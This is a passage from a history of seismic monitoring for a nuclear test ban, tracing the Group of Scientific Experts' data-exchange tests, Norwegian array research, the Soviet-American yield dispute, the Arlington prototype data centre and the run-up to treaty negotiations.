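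Many of the messages were hard to use. Transmission errors had garbled only 4 or 5 per cent of the messages that arrived, but nearly half contained some irregularity, usually because the sender had not followed the agreed format or because the instructions were ambiguous. About 30 per cent were duplicates, and one message arrived 24 times. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) describes the effect on the Washington centre. (Carl Romney was the seismologist whose pessimistic estimates had shaped the debate in 1959.) The staff had to keep rewriting their program for reading the messages as participants departed from the format in new ways. Their computers were overloaded and sometimes crashed. In November they replaced their 75-baud line to the weather network with a 1,200-baud line, a change they later considered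 crucial to the test.

The group's simpler recommendations were at least six weeks of preparation instead of two, weekly reports from every country on its message traffic, and a single coordinated procedure for requesting repeats. It also made a more expensive recommendation, that stations use modern seismographs that recorded continuously in digital form and met common standards, because the work had been easier and the signal measurements more precise at digital stations. The experts had recommended this in every earlier report, and now had two months of evidence from 37 countries to support it.

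### Three centres, three lists of events

The centres received the telegrams separately and worked out independently which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion. Between them they located 953 events in the 49 days of the main phase, but their lists differed:

| Centre | Events listed | Also listed by Moscow | Also listed by Stockholm | Also listed by Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
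| Moscow | 415 | | 87% | 87% |
| Stockholm | 761 | 47% | | 80% |
| Washington | 757 | 48% | 80% | |

One reason was that the centres did not have the same data. A message that reached Stockholm might never reach Moscow, and some centres ignored stations that had joined late. Another was that they had different rules for accepting an event. Stockholm and Washington used a Swedish program that could identify a possible event from three or four stations. Their seismologists then rejected nearly a fifth of these events, for instance because the program had split one earthquake into two. In Moscow an analyst sorted the signals into groups first, and the program that located events needed eight to ten stations to be reliable. Moscow therefore listed far fewer events and rejected almost none.

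The longer lists were not necessarily better, because the group did not settle how many of the events based on data from only a few stations were real. A system that lists false events creates suspicions that governments then have to clear up. In the last two weeks, the centres compared their results and tried to reconcile them. The share of Stockholm's events that Moscow also listed then rose from 47 to 69 per cent, although better message traffic may account for part of the increase.

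The lists were also weak on an event's depth and on how its surface-wave and interior-wave magnitudes compared, the two things a government would most want to know about a suspicious event. For about 75 per cent of events, the margin of error was larger than the estimated depth, and Stockholm could obtain both magnitudes for at most 20 per cent of events above magnitude 4.5. The group rightly warned against judging a future network by these figures, since nobody had chosen the stations for good coverage. But better coverage would not have solved every problem. About half of all the reported signals matched no signal from any other station, and a centre could not find out why without the recorded waveforms, which the telegrams did not include.

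### A small array in a Norwegian forest

Researchers in Norway were meanwhile finding out how much more information they could get from waveforms. In April 1976, because of a budget cut, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, proposed to shrink the large array it financed in Norway from 22 clusters of short-period seismometers to three. The Norwegians went to Washington and persuaded ARPA to keep seven. The Americans needed only three of these for monitoring, so the researchers could use the other four for experiments.

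In October 1979 they set out six seismometers within an area about two kilometres across to find out whether such a small array could locate an event up to 3,000 km away by itself. Until then seismologists had needed several stations around the event. Ringdal and colleagues describe the new procedure, which Mykkeltveit and Ringdal presented in 1980. A computer measures the speed and direction of each wave as it crosses the array. The speed distinguishes P-waves from slower waves called Lg, which travel through the Earth's crust. The direction points back to the source, and the delay between the two waves gives the distance. At typical speeds of 8 km a second for the P-wave and 3.5 km a second for Lg, a delay of 80 seconds means the source is about 500 km away.

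These locations differed from those of the whole Nordic station network by a median of 30 km. That is about the closest agreement the comparison could show, because the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 km or more. The result mattered for verification because the United States wanted monitoring stations on Soviet territory, and one compact installation now seemed able to do work that had previously taken several stations.

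The final version, called NORESS, had 25 seismometers, one in the centre and the rest in four rings. Norwegian and American engineers built it in the summer of 1984, just before the GSE began its test by telegram. NORESS sent its complete recordings without delay, by landline to a data centre near Oslo and by satellite to three centres in the United States. Seismologists soon had similar arrays in Finland, northern Norway and West Germany.

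Norway and the United States officially opened NORESS on 3 June 1985. The American ambassador brought a letter of congratulation from President Reagan, whose administration had declined three years earlier to resume talks on a comprehensive ban. Over the next four days, the Norwegians showed the array to 84 people from 41 countries, mostly diplomats and seismologists from the CD. Norway also paid for a chartered plane from Geneva. It concluded from this Oslo workshop that a global network should use the most modern technology available when states built it. It also named the remaining problems: very small explosions, explosions in underground cavities, and the loss of sensitivity just after a large earthquake.

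### Looking for hidden tests at higher frequencies

Most of the energy that reaches a distant station is in slow vibrations, so analysts of the large Norwegian array had mainly used frequencies between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second (hertz). After the array's reduction in 1976, the researchers adjusted some of its instruments to record up to 8 hertz and soon obtained an unusual recording.

On 14 September 1979 the array picked up an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The signal from an underground explosion of less than one kiloton at the test site in Kazakhstan arrived about a minute later. The trace shows a large earthquake when the usual filter is applied, but the explosion stands out clearly with a filter that passes only 3.2 to 5.2 hertz. NORSAR published both traces in November 1984.

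The recording establishes that a state that wanted to hide a test could not count on an earthquake to cover the explosion at every frequency. Ringdal and colleagues consider that it effectively eliminated the possibility of hiding a test behind an earthquake, which claims too much for one recording. The earthquake was some 5,000 km from the explosion and much farther from Norway, so its high frequencies had faded more on the way. A state that wanted to hide a test would fire it close to an earthquake, where the difference in fading would be smaller, though it would have to keep a device ready underground until a large enough earthquake happened nearby. Seven months after NORSAR published the traces, Norway still listed the period after a large earthquake among the unsolved problems.

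High frequencies also seemed likely to help with decoupling, the muffling of an explosion in a large cavity. In theory, a cavity would weaken high-frequency waves less than low-frequency ones. In 1986 the researchers installed an instrument at NORESS that recorded up to 50 hertz, and found useful high-frequency energy from events within a few thousand kilometres. This was a good reason to put stations close to possible test sites, but it did not yet show that high frequencies would solve the problem of decoupling. Small explosions in Sweden directly confirmed the theory only in 2000 and 2001.

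### The Soviet Union accepts waveforms

The GSE could not simply adopt these methods, because they all required waveforms and the 1978 design provided for waveforms only on request. The Soviet Union and its allies did not want to go further than that. Ringdal and colleagues recall these countries as cautious and preferring small steps.

The Soviet government's official view was that national monitoring and basic data were enough, but it probably also had reasons that it did not put in working papers. Level I data consist of a few numbers that a station's own analysts have chosen and measured, whereas waveforms let foreign analysts do the measuring. Waveforms from stations deep inside the Soviet Union would have contained signals too weak to reach other countries. They would also have helped the United States estimate the yields of Soviet tests, some of which it suspected of breaking the 150-kiloton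 limit. Equipment may also have been a factor, because during GSETT-1 the Moscow centre punched incoming messages onto paper tape and fed the tape into its computer, a method unsuited to large volumes of digital recordings.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and that August the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. Because the Soviet government wanted a test ban, it now had an interest in showing that others could verify one. In July 1986 its ambassador to the CD, Victor Israelyan, told the conference that digital recording and better ways to send waveforms and process them at international centres would make the GSE's system much more effective. In August the Soviet delegation submitted a working paper proposing an exchange of Level II data.

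Israelyan's technical argument was not new. The GSE had been asking for digital stations since its first report, and Norway had demonstrated the rest a year earlier. So the research explains what the Soviet Union agreed to in 1986 better than why it agreed then. Without the change of leadership, the same evidence would probably have continued to lead only to small steps.

The new policy also allowed Soviet members of the GSE to attend technical workshops outside Geneva, which they had not done for many years. In May 1987 a group of them spent four days at NORSAR. Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, was with them, and a Norwegian diplomat overheard him call the demonstration of NORESS "amazing". Chinese experts had made their first visit in September 1986. China had taken no part in the original design, but Console identifies a Chinese expert in the GSE's official photograph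 of July 1986.

The group could now redesign its system. In 1987, according to Console, it proposed a set of several international data centres working together. The full redesign followed in the GSE's fifth report, on 17 March 1989. It kept the main parts of the 1978 plan but updated them with ten years of progress in digital recording, computing and data transmission. The centres would now use waveforms as well as the measurements that stations sent them. Norway argued in a series of working papers for including small arrays like NORESS in the network. The group did not test the new design on a global scale until 1991.

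### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists installed foreign instruments on Soviet soil under a private agreement before the governments arranged to do so. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The US government was not a party to the agreement. In July, the month of Israelyan's statement, American university seismologists and Soviet colleagues began recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 km from the Kazakh test site. They later added two more stations in the region, and the project set up stations around the Nevada site.

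The two governments had negotiated over stations on Soviet territory without result in 1963 and again in 1980. Under the private project, American scientists and their equipment were in Kazakhstan within about two months of signing.

The project could do this partly because the scientists asked for less. They were there to study how seismic waves travel through the region and how quiet the sites were. They had no right to check on Soviet tests, and at first the Soviet Union was not testing. When it resumed testing in February 1987, the Soviet authorities required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions. In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan to find out what the stations could record. The project showed that Soviet officials would tolerate foreign seismometers near a test site, and it gave seismologists data they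 had wanted for decades. It did not settle whether the Soviet Union had been keeping to the 150-kiloton limit.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set the 150-kiloton limit. Neither had ratified it by 1984, and each had to estimate the other's yields from a distance. That year the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations.

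The difficulty lay in the step from magnitude to yield, which depends on the test site. Nevada is geologically young and still deforming, and the rock beneath its test site absorbs much of the energy of a seismic wave, while the old, stable rock of the Kazakh site lets more of it through. The two formulas that Richards and Zavales give for these sites show how much this matters near the limit. For a Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kt, the logarithm of the yield is 2.18 and the Kazakh formula gives

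m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08

An analyst who put this magnitude into the Nevada formula would get

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

which is a yield of about 470 kt. A test that just complied with the treaty would appear to be three times over the limit.

American seismologists knew about this difference in general, but they had no Soviet explosion of known yield from which to calculate the size of the correction. Even after they allowed for the rock, some explosions in the southern part of the Kazakh site looked well above 150 kt.

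In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli suggested using the Lg wave in place of the P-wave. P-waves to distant stations travel through the deep rock below the test site, where conditions vary over short distances. Lg stays in the crust and spreads out along many paths, so local peculiarities tend to average out. Nuttli had to work from paper records. Ringdal and his colleague Hokland then used digital recordings from the large Norwegian array, 4,000 km from the site, and averaged the strength of the Lg wave over time instead of measuring one peak. In 1987 they reported that explosions in the south of the test site produced systematically larger P-waves, relative to their Lg waves, than explosions in the north. The suspicious tests were in the south, where P-waves exaggerated the yield.

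This was strong evidence that the accusation was mistaken, but it was still an inference from seismic waves. For the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments agreed to let each other measure an explosion at the test site. The United States fired its shot in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union fired one in the southern part of the Kazakh site on 14 September. The Americans brought CORRTEX, a system that uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it moves outwards. The rate at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is travelling, and specialists can calculate the yield from that speed. This method does not depend on how seismic waves travel to a distant station.

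The two explosions had similar yields, yet NORESS recorded the Nevada shot at magnitude 5.1 and the Kazakh shot at 6.9, a difference of about 60 times in ground motion. Ringdal and colleagues use these readings to illustrate why the Americans had been worried, and they point to the geology of the two test sites, which can explain only part of the difference. At 150 kt the formulas give 5.68 for Nevada and 6.08 for Kazakhstan, a gap of only 0.4. Those formulas describe magnitudes averaged over many stations, whereas 5.1 and 6.9 come from a single array, whose location the Norwegians had chosen partly because the ground there focuses signals from the Kazakh site. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from this focusing and from other differences between the two paths to Norway. Either way, an analyst has to calibrate the station as well as the test site.

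The Lg wave gave a much less alarming result. The Norwegian array measured the Soviet explosion at an Lg magnitude of 5.97, which was consistent with a yield within the limit and with earlier explosions in the southern part of the site. Since the yield of this shot was known, earlier shots with similar Lg waves had probably been of similar size, however large their P-waves. In 1992 Ringdal and two colleagues, one British and one American, published Lg estimates for 100 presumed nuclear tests at the site.

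The calibrated explosion removed the main reason for thinking that some earlier tests had not complied, though it could not prove that all of them had. Ringdal and colleagues report no further sign of controversy between the two governments over yields. They are describing a success of their own institute, but the governments' actions fit their account. In June 1990 the two sides signed a new verification protocol that provided for measurements at the test sites, and in December the 1974 treaty entered into force. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear explosion, on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

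## Two more global tests and a working prototype, 1991 to 2000

The GSE's 1989 redesign depended on waveforms, and in its second global test, GSETT-2, the group tried sending them around the world every day. The main phase ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and covered 42 days of data. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations, 12 of them arrays. There were slightly fewer countries and stations than in 1984, but the group asked much more of each participant. Analysts at a national data centre measured the signals as before, cut out the matching pieces of waveform, and sent the measurements and waveforms to four experimental international centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.

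The preliminary results, which the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published that August, show that participants had become much better at exchanging data. In 1984 nearly half the messages had contained some irregularity, whereas in 1991 fewer than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages had format errors. National centres sent about 500 megabytes in total, or roughly 12 megabytes a day, which was 40 times what the group had expected in 1979 from an entire network sending only Level I data. (Console gives a lower figure for 1991, 3.1 megabytes a day.) The weather network, which had carried the telegrams of 1984, could not easily handle such volumes, so many countries used computer networks or dial-up lines instead, though several others could still send data only over the weather network.

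### Four centres and one bulletin

Each of the four centres compiled its own list of events and compared it with the others' lists every day. They took turns merging the lists into a final bulletin. They did this over high-speed links, including a satellite link between Moscow and Washington that began working a week into the test.

The merging went badly. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' reports, 60 per cent appeared in at least three, and the rest appeared in only one or two. The bulletins were due after seven days but were generally a day or two late, and a few were more than two weeks late. About a fifth of the signal measurements had reached the centres after the deadline. More than half of the measurements matched no event, partly because about half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts too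 small for other stations to record.

When centres asked for extra waveform recordings, their analysts found several hundred signals that the national analysts had not reported. The waveforms also helped them estimate the depth of events better than in 1984. But even the larger earthquakes in the final bulletins were scattered around the plate boundaries instead of lying along them, so the group had to rework the bulletins before it could assess them properly.

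North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* gives the difficulty of reconciling the four lists as a main reason why the experts now preferred a single centre. Additional centres are unnecessary when they all agree, and someone has to decide between them when they don't. The group had originally planned for several because the Soviet Union insisted on having one, and GSETT-2 showed the difficulties this would cause in daily operation.

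The political reason for the concession was also disappearing. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and North and Stead write that rapid political change removed the old objections to sending continuous waveforms as they were recorded. With continuous recordings, a centre could search for signals itself instead of relying on those national analysts had picked out. States also gained another safeguard against a biased centre, because any national data centre could receive the same recordings and check the results without a rival centre being set up.

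### Two kinds of station

Continuous links to every station would have been expensive, and GSETT-2 suggested that many stations did not need them. Arrays and other sensitive stations at quiet inland sites detected far more than stations on coasts and islands, where the sea makes the ground noisy. But the coastal and island stations were still important for some events.

This makes sense because detecting an event and locating it require different data. To detect a weak event, a centre needs continuous data from a few very quiet stations. To locate the event, it needs data from stations on several sides of the source, preferably close to it, but only for the few minutes when the waves arrive. The group therefore divided its network into about 50 primary stations, which would send data continuously, and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations, which would store their recordings and send segments on request.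 It set out this plan in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), dated 25 March.

Later costs supported the decision. A continuous international link cost about $100,000 a year on average, so connecting 90 auxiliary stations the same way would have added about $9 million a year.

### GSETT-3 starts up

The third global test, GSETT-3, was meant to test the whole system together. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, lists three aims: to develop and test new ideas for a monitoring system, to give the CD practical technical information, and to build something that could adapt to whatever a treaty might require. The group had dismantled the system after a few weeks in 1984 and 1991, but because of the third aim, it did not plan to do so this time. By the time full operation began, the CD was negotiating a treaty.

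In May 1993 two analysts at the centre began working two days a week on data from northern Europe. The network became global in February 1994, and analysis increased to three days a week that September and four in October. From 1 January 1995 the centre analysed data for every day of the week.

In August 1994 the group planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. Two years later, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations had taken part. Ringdal admits in *Monitoring a CTBT* that recruitment was harder and much slower than expected, and that many newcomers joined only because another country gave them money or equipment. Dahlman, the group's chairman, told the CD in August 1996 that regional workshops had been very useful for attracting participants, but that the group had held them only in the last year and should have started earlier (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven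 Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 1996).

Published counts of the participating countries range from 45 to 60, mostly because they measure different things. Ringdal's figure of 45, from January 1996, covers only countries that were then sending station data. The group's own evaluation, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), counts 49 countries with stations and 11 that contributed in other ways, such as bulletins from their national networks, for a total of 60. North and Stead's "over 50" fits that total. Ringdal and colleagues give the same 60 countries, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations for the year 2000, but these are probably the 1996 figures carried forward. The network changed considerably on 1 October 1996 (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996), and the number of stations fell after the middle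 of that year.

### The centre in Arlington

The United States offered to host the single data centre, and the GSE accepted. The centre, at the Center for Monitoring Research in Arlington, Virginia, became known as the Prototype International Data Centre. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid a contractor, SAIC, to develop the software. The United States also used this software at its own national data centre, so the spending served its own needs too.

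According to Ringdal and colleagues, the centre had about 50 full-time employees and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The group's evaluation lists 65 people, about 50 of them on seismic work, including eight to ten visiting specialists. In 1995 the staff analysed 20,224 events, which works out at roughly $1,500 an event, although the centre also had to develop a system nobody had built before.

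GSETT-3 had no common budget. Each country paid for what it contributed, and the United States paid the most because it covered the centre and many of the links from foreign stations. Prices for these links often reflected local charges, so they varied widely and had little to do with distance or the amount of data. About 24 auxiliary stations could be reached only by telephone. At several dollars a minute and an average of five minutes a call, the bill for one station could exceed $5,000 a month. More than 50 others answered automatically by e-mail over the internet, which was then free to users. In late 1998 the centre stopped calling the telephone stations and used only the auxiliary stations with the e-mail system.

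Visitors from more than 30 countries helped develop, run or evaluate the centre. They were experienced seismologists, but each needed six weeks to six months of further training, depending on the job. Norway and Australia also contributed software.

Computers at the centre first searched the continuous data from the primary stations for signals, grouped the signals into events and drew up a list. They used this list to choose auxiliary stations and request their recordings, then calculated the locations again. A second round of requests led to the third and best automatic list, about ten hours after an event. Analysts then turned this list into the final product, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, by discarding false events, correcting the others and adding any that the computers had missed. According to the evaluation's estimate, at least 11 experienced analysts were needed to finish a day's data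 within 48 hours.

From January 1995 to February 2000 these bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. The only gap was from 8 to 14 May 1995, when a disk failure brought down the database despite a duplicate set of disks. The bulletins varied in thoroughness because analysts did not always scan the raw recordings for events that the computers had missed, which was the slowest part of their work. In 1995 they sometimes lacked the time. They scanned the recordings for almost every day in the first half of 1996, but on 25 June the centre gave up daily scanning. Ten days earlier it had also begun fitting seven days of data into a five-day working week, so some bulletins took up to 120 hours.

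The centre archived about a million megabytes a year, or some 2.7 gigabytes a day, over 200 times the daily flow from national centres in 1991. Console puts today's flow at 36 gigabytes a day.

Seismologists outside arms control benefited at once. The US Geological Survey began using the centre's measurements in 1995, and the number of earthquakes listed with a magnitude in its bulletin rose sharply that year. The International Seismological Centre, which normally finds some earthquakes that no one else has listed, found fewer, especially in the southern oceans, because the Arlington centre had already reported them.

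### How a computer finds an event

The hardest step to automate was association, which means deciding which signals at different stations came from the same source. Traditional programs began with a trial location and searched for a combination of signals that fit it. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If five stations have each recorded ten signals, there are 100,000 ways to choose one signal from each. Search rules can rule out most of these, but a large earthquake followed by hundreds of aftershocks can still overwhelm the program. An earthquake of magnitude 8.2 near the Kurile Islands caused this problem for the program in Arlington on 4 October 1994.

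Ringdal and Kværna had developed a different method at NORSAR in 1989, called generalized beamforming. The method lines up the detections of a whole network much as an array lines up the records of its seismometers. It starts with a grid of possible sources and calculates in advance how long a wave would take from each grid point to each station. For every detection and every grid point, the computer then works out

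origin time = arrival time − predicted travel time

The origin time is when an event at a given grid point would have had to happen to cause a given detection. If detections at enough stations give nearly the same origin time for one grid point, the computer declares an event there.

In a simple example, three stations, A, B and C, are at the corners of a triangle about 600 km across, with three grid points inside it. P-waves travel at 8 km a second. A detects signals at 157 and 180 seconds, B at 135 and C at 151, all measured from the same starting time. Signals count as an event only if the origin times calculated from all three stations are within five seconds of each other.

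| Grid point | Travel time to A, B and C | Origin time from A | From B | From C | Stations that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35, 56, 52 | 122 or 145 | 79 | 99 | 1 |
| 2 | 56, 35, 52 | 101 or 124 | 100 | 99 | 3 |
| 3 | 63, 63, 25 | 94 or 117 | 72 | 126 | 1 |

At grid point 2, signals from all three stations give an origin time of about 100, so the computer declares an event there. A's second signal doesn't match the others and may have come from a quarry near the station. The computer makes one subtraction for each detection at each grid point instead of trying combinations of detections, so doubling the detections only about doubles the subtractions.

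The grid for the whole Earth had 2,562 points, about 450 km apart on average. A real source usually lies between points, so the search has to allow for some disagreement in the origin times. The computer can then repeat the search on a finer grid around the best point. The centre's rules for what counted as an event also used the direction and speed of a wave, which an array can measure. These rules were looser for the automatic lists than for the final bulletin, so the computers would propose weak events that the analysts could accept or reject.

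According to its own records, the Arlington centre began using a global version of this method, called Global Association, on 1 March 1996. It had run an older program, ESAL, since May 1993, so GSETT-3 spent its first 14 months of full operation without its best-known algorithm. Ringdal and colleagues suggest instead that the centre used the global version from the start, which the records contradict.

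The results improved after the change. In 1995 analysts had to add 30 per cent of the events in the final bulletin because the automatic lists had missed them. By the middle of 1996 the share was 15 per cent, even though analysts were scanning the recordings more thoroughly than in 1995. The improvement was partly due to a new signal-detection program that the centre had installed in January 1996. By 2000 the share was about 10 per cent, but analysts had stopped daily scanning by then, so they were less likely to find missed events. They were still rejecting about half of the events on the automatic list, as they had in 1996. The centre accepted this because stricter rules would have made the computers miss more real events.

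### What the network might have missed

A bulletin lists events that the network found. A government checking a test ban also wants to know what could have happened without being detected. The usual answer is a detection threshold, the magnitude of the smallest event at a given place that the network could be expected to detect and locate, for example with signals at three stations. But this threshold describes the network's general capability, not what it could have missed at a test site at a particular time, when one station may have been noisy and another out of order.

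Ringdal and Kværna's second method, threshold monitoring, addresses this. It uses the ground motion that each station actually recorded to calculate the largest event that could have happened at a given place and time. Suppose a computer checks the recordings at three stations for the moments when waves from a particular test site would have arrived. The motion at station A is no larger than an event of magnitude 3.0 at the site would have caused there. For B the corresponding magnitude is 2.4, and for C it is 2.8. An event of magnitude 2.7 would have shaken the ground at B more than B recorded, so it did not happen. The upper limit for that moment is about 2.4, which comes from the single most sensitive station. To detect an event under the three-station rule, the network would need a signal that stood out from the noise even at A, so the event would have to be larger than 3.0. (A real calculation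 also has to allow for the way amplitudes vary from one event to the next.)

Ringdal and Kværna tried this on recordings from 24 October 1990, the day of the last Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. They used three Nordic arrays and calculated the upper limit for the test site continuously through the day. For each array alone, the limit rose many times, whenever waves from another event shook the ground. When they combined the arrays, most of these peaks shrank or disappeared, because a local blast rarely disturbs all three at the right moments. The peak from the explosion remained, along with two just before midnight from earthquakes in western China. An analyst looking for a hidden test that day would have needed to examine only a few short periods closely.

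Ringdal and colleagues estimate that the method could improve monitoring of Novaya Zemlya by about one magnitude unit compared with standard processing. They are assessing their own method, and the site has unusually good coverage, so the gain would probably be smaller in most other places. The method sets an upper limit on the size of any event that could have taken place, but it cannot show that one did. A high limit means only that the station data could not rule out an event up to that size. Kværna helped to install an experimental version in Arlington, and the centre began publishing maps of the results in January 1999.

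### The group evaluates its own system

In August 1996, at its last session, the GSE completed its report on the first year and a half of GSETT-3. Its evaluators knew the system well but were not running the centre. They were frank about the design's faults, even though their own group had produced it.

They concluded that the basic design worked and that one centre of this size could collect the data, analyse them on time and distribute the results. In north-western Europe, North America, Central Asia and Australia, the network had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event of about magnitude 3.6. A fully coupled explosion of 1 kt would measure 3.9 by the formula for Nevada and 4.45 by the formula for eastern Kazakhstan. The 90 per cent threshold was below 4.2 in most of South America but between 4.2 and 4.6 over most of the southern oceans, where there were few stations.

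Locations were much less satisfactory. The goal for the treaty's network was to place an event within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, which is a circle with a radius of about 18 km. The evaluators looked at the error areas that the centre had calculated for events from January to May 1996:

| Magnitude | Events | Error area under 1,000 km² | Error area over 10,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.0 | 7,531 | 15% | 42% |
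| 4.0 to 4.5 | 2,915 | 28% | 26% |
| 4.5 to 5.0 | 602 | 57% | 11% |
| 5.0 to 5.5 | 111 | 91% | 3% |
| Above 5.5 | 25 | 100% | 0% |

A small nuclear test would most likely fall in the first two rows, where the centre usually missed the goal. The true errors could be even larger, because several countries found events whose real location was outside the calculated area. Seismic waves travel faster through some regions than others, and the centre was mostly using average speeds. The remedy was calibration, in which seismologists take events with known locations, such as mine blasts, and measure how much earlier or later than predicted the waves arrive at each station. Small trials had improved location estimates considerably, but calibrating the whole world region by region would take years.

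Like the centres of 1984, the centre was also weak at measuring depth and surface-wave magnitude, which help to distinguish earthquakes from explosions. For 70 per cent of events, the computer or an analyst had assigned a depth, usually zero, instead of measuring it. The centre could measure a surface-wave magnitude for fewer than 8 per cent. These figures are less damning because most of the events were small and produced weak surface waves, but a state would also want to keep a secret test small.

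Some of the evidence for the network's sensitivity was weaker than it appeared. The centre's body-wave magnitudes were 0.21 to 0.25 units lower than the US Geological Survey's for the same events, so its bulletins seemed to contain more very small events than they did. The evaluators warned that this could make the network look more sensitive than it was. The US bulletin was also becoming less useful for comparison, because it had begun to incorporate GSETT-3 data.

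In May 1996, two teams of analysts independently processed the same data to test how much the final bulletin depended on who produced it. Their results differed mainly for events near the limit of what the network could detect. This suggests that some of the disagreement between the four centres of 1991 would have remained even if they had received identical data.

Most data losses happened at the stations, because of power cuts, lightning or broken equipment. The group wanted 99 per cent of each primary station's data to reach the centre, but only France and Japan managed this over long periods. Most national data centres worked office hours, so a fault on a Friday evening might have to wait until Monday. Thirty-four countries had promised bulletins from their national networks, but only 23 had sent any.

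The auxiliary stations were not yet doing what the group had intended. In the second half of 1995 the Arlington centre sent them about half a million requests for data, but it located 37 per cent of the events in its bulletins without their data. The computers based these requests on an automatic list of events, so they sometimes requested data for false events and never requested any for events that analysts added later. The evaluators recommended a second round of requests after the analysts had finished. But the centre had used much more auxiliary data in a trial in July 1996 and had found only minor improvements, so better calibration probably mattered more.

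The report recommended that the centre put improvements, above all calibration, ahead of its daily bulletins. The group also wanted experts independent of the future centre to review its methods regularly, and it asked for spare equipment and better protection against tampering. Engineers had successfully tested digital signatures, which show whether anyone has altered a station's data, but on only one sensor.

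### The move to Vienna

By August 1996 the test network included 32 of the 50 primary stations proposed for the treaty's monitoring system, but only 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones. The GSE had taken whatever auxiliary stations countries could offer, and these were mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, while the treaty needed more even coverage. On 1 October the participants changed the network to match the treaty's list as closely as they could. Norway's array on Spitsbergen, for example, changed from a primary station to an auxiliary one.

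Dahlman had asked in August for the test to continue until a new organisation could take over and pay for the work, and it continued for more than three years. Meanwhile, the Arlington centre added data from sensors that detect underwater sound and radioactivity in 1996, and from sensors that detect low-frequency sound in the air in 1998. Eventually it received data from more than 200 facilities, and over 15 per cent of the events in its bulletins included signals that had travelled through the ocean as sound.

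According to North and Stead, who worked on the Arlington centre, GSETT-3 ended on 20 February 2000, when the International Data Centre in Vienna took over the bulletins and the distribution of data. The Arlington centre stopped issuing a bulletin for every day but stayed open with three analysts to test improvements. Ringdal and colleagues write, less exactly, that it closed in March 2000.

The centre also still had to deliver software, which the United States donated to the treaty organisation along with its documentation. The centre sent the programs in a series of releases. The third was due in September 2000, and the last followed early in 2002. The GSE's documentation for the test covered the plan, operating procedures, stations and evaluation in about 1,000 pages. The group had meant much of it to become the basis for the new system's manuals, but parts were already out of date in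 1996 because the software kept changing.

The public lost some access in the process. Since January 1995 anyone had been able to look up the Arlington centre's results on the web. In April 2000 the centre put everything produced after 20 February on a secure server.

Many people who had worked on GSETT-3 also moved on to the new system. Console recalls that several analysts and engineers trained in Arlington later supported the work in Vienna, and that many GSE members joined the organisation's staff or represented their countries there. Bernt Hokland, NORSAR's chief analyst, spent eight months at the Arlington centre in 1995 and later worked in Vienna for seven years as a lead analyst.

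## What the negotiators took from the experts, 1994 to 1996

The CD began negotiating a comprehensive test ban in January 1994, while the GSE was still setting up its third global monitoring test. The experts had offered a design in 1978 and a better one in 1989, but neither had led governments to negotiate. By 1994 four of the five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing, mostly for reasons that had little to do with seismology.

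### Why governments were ready to negotiate

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) is a detailed history of the talks, which Johnson followed from Geneva for a group of British organisations. The sequence of events supports the credit she gives protesters for the halt in testing, though her earlier work coordinating Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban may have inclined her to favour them. A popular movement against the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan formed in 1989 after underground tests leaked radioactive material, and the Soviet Union stopped testing the following year. France suspended testing in April 1992, when President Mitterrand faced a growing challenge from the Greens. In the United States, members of Congress who wanted a ban attached a nine-month moratorium to a bill on energy and water spending. President Bush opposed the moratorium but signed the bill that autumn because it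 also contained money for states he needed in the coming election. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and Britain, which used the American test site, had to stop as well.

The end of the Cold War made it easier for these governments to go without testing. They also faced a deadline in 1995, when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, had to decide whether to extend it. A dispute over the test ban had already kept the parties from agreeing on a final document in 1990.

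China went on testing, and on 5 October 1993 VERTIC, a small British research organisation, used public satellite images, seismic data and a few laptop computers to work out the time and place of a Chinese explosion within hours. China first suggested that it had been an earthquake, but admitted the test the next day. Johnson thinks the episode reassured delegates that they could verify a ban. The case was easy because China's test site was already known, but it embarrassed the Chinese government, which then publicly committed itself to a ban by 1996.

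The CD had agreed that August to negotiate. According to Ringdal and colleagues, it also decided in December that the negotiators would take the GSE's work into account.

### From GSETT-3 to the treaty's station list

In March 1994 members of the GSE presented their plan for GSETT-3 to the negotiators. The delegates realised that the future treaty organisation could take over the design of the data centre directly, which would save a good deal of money.

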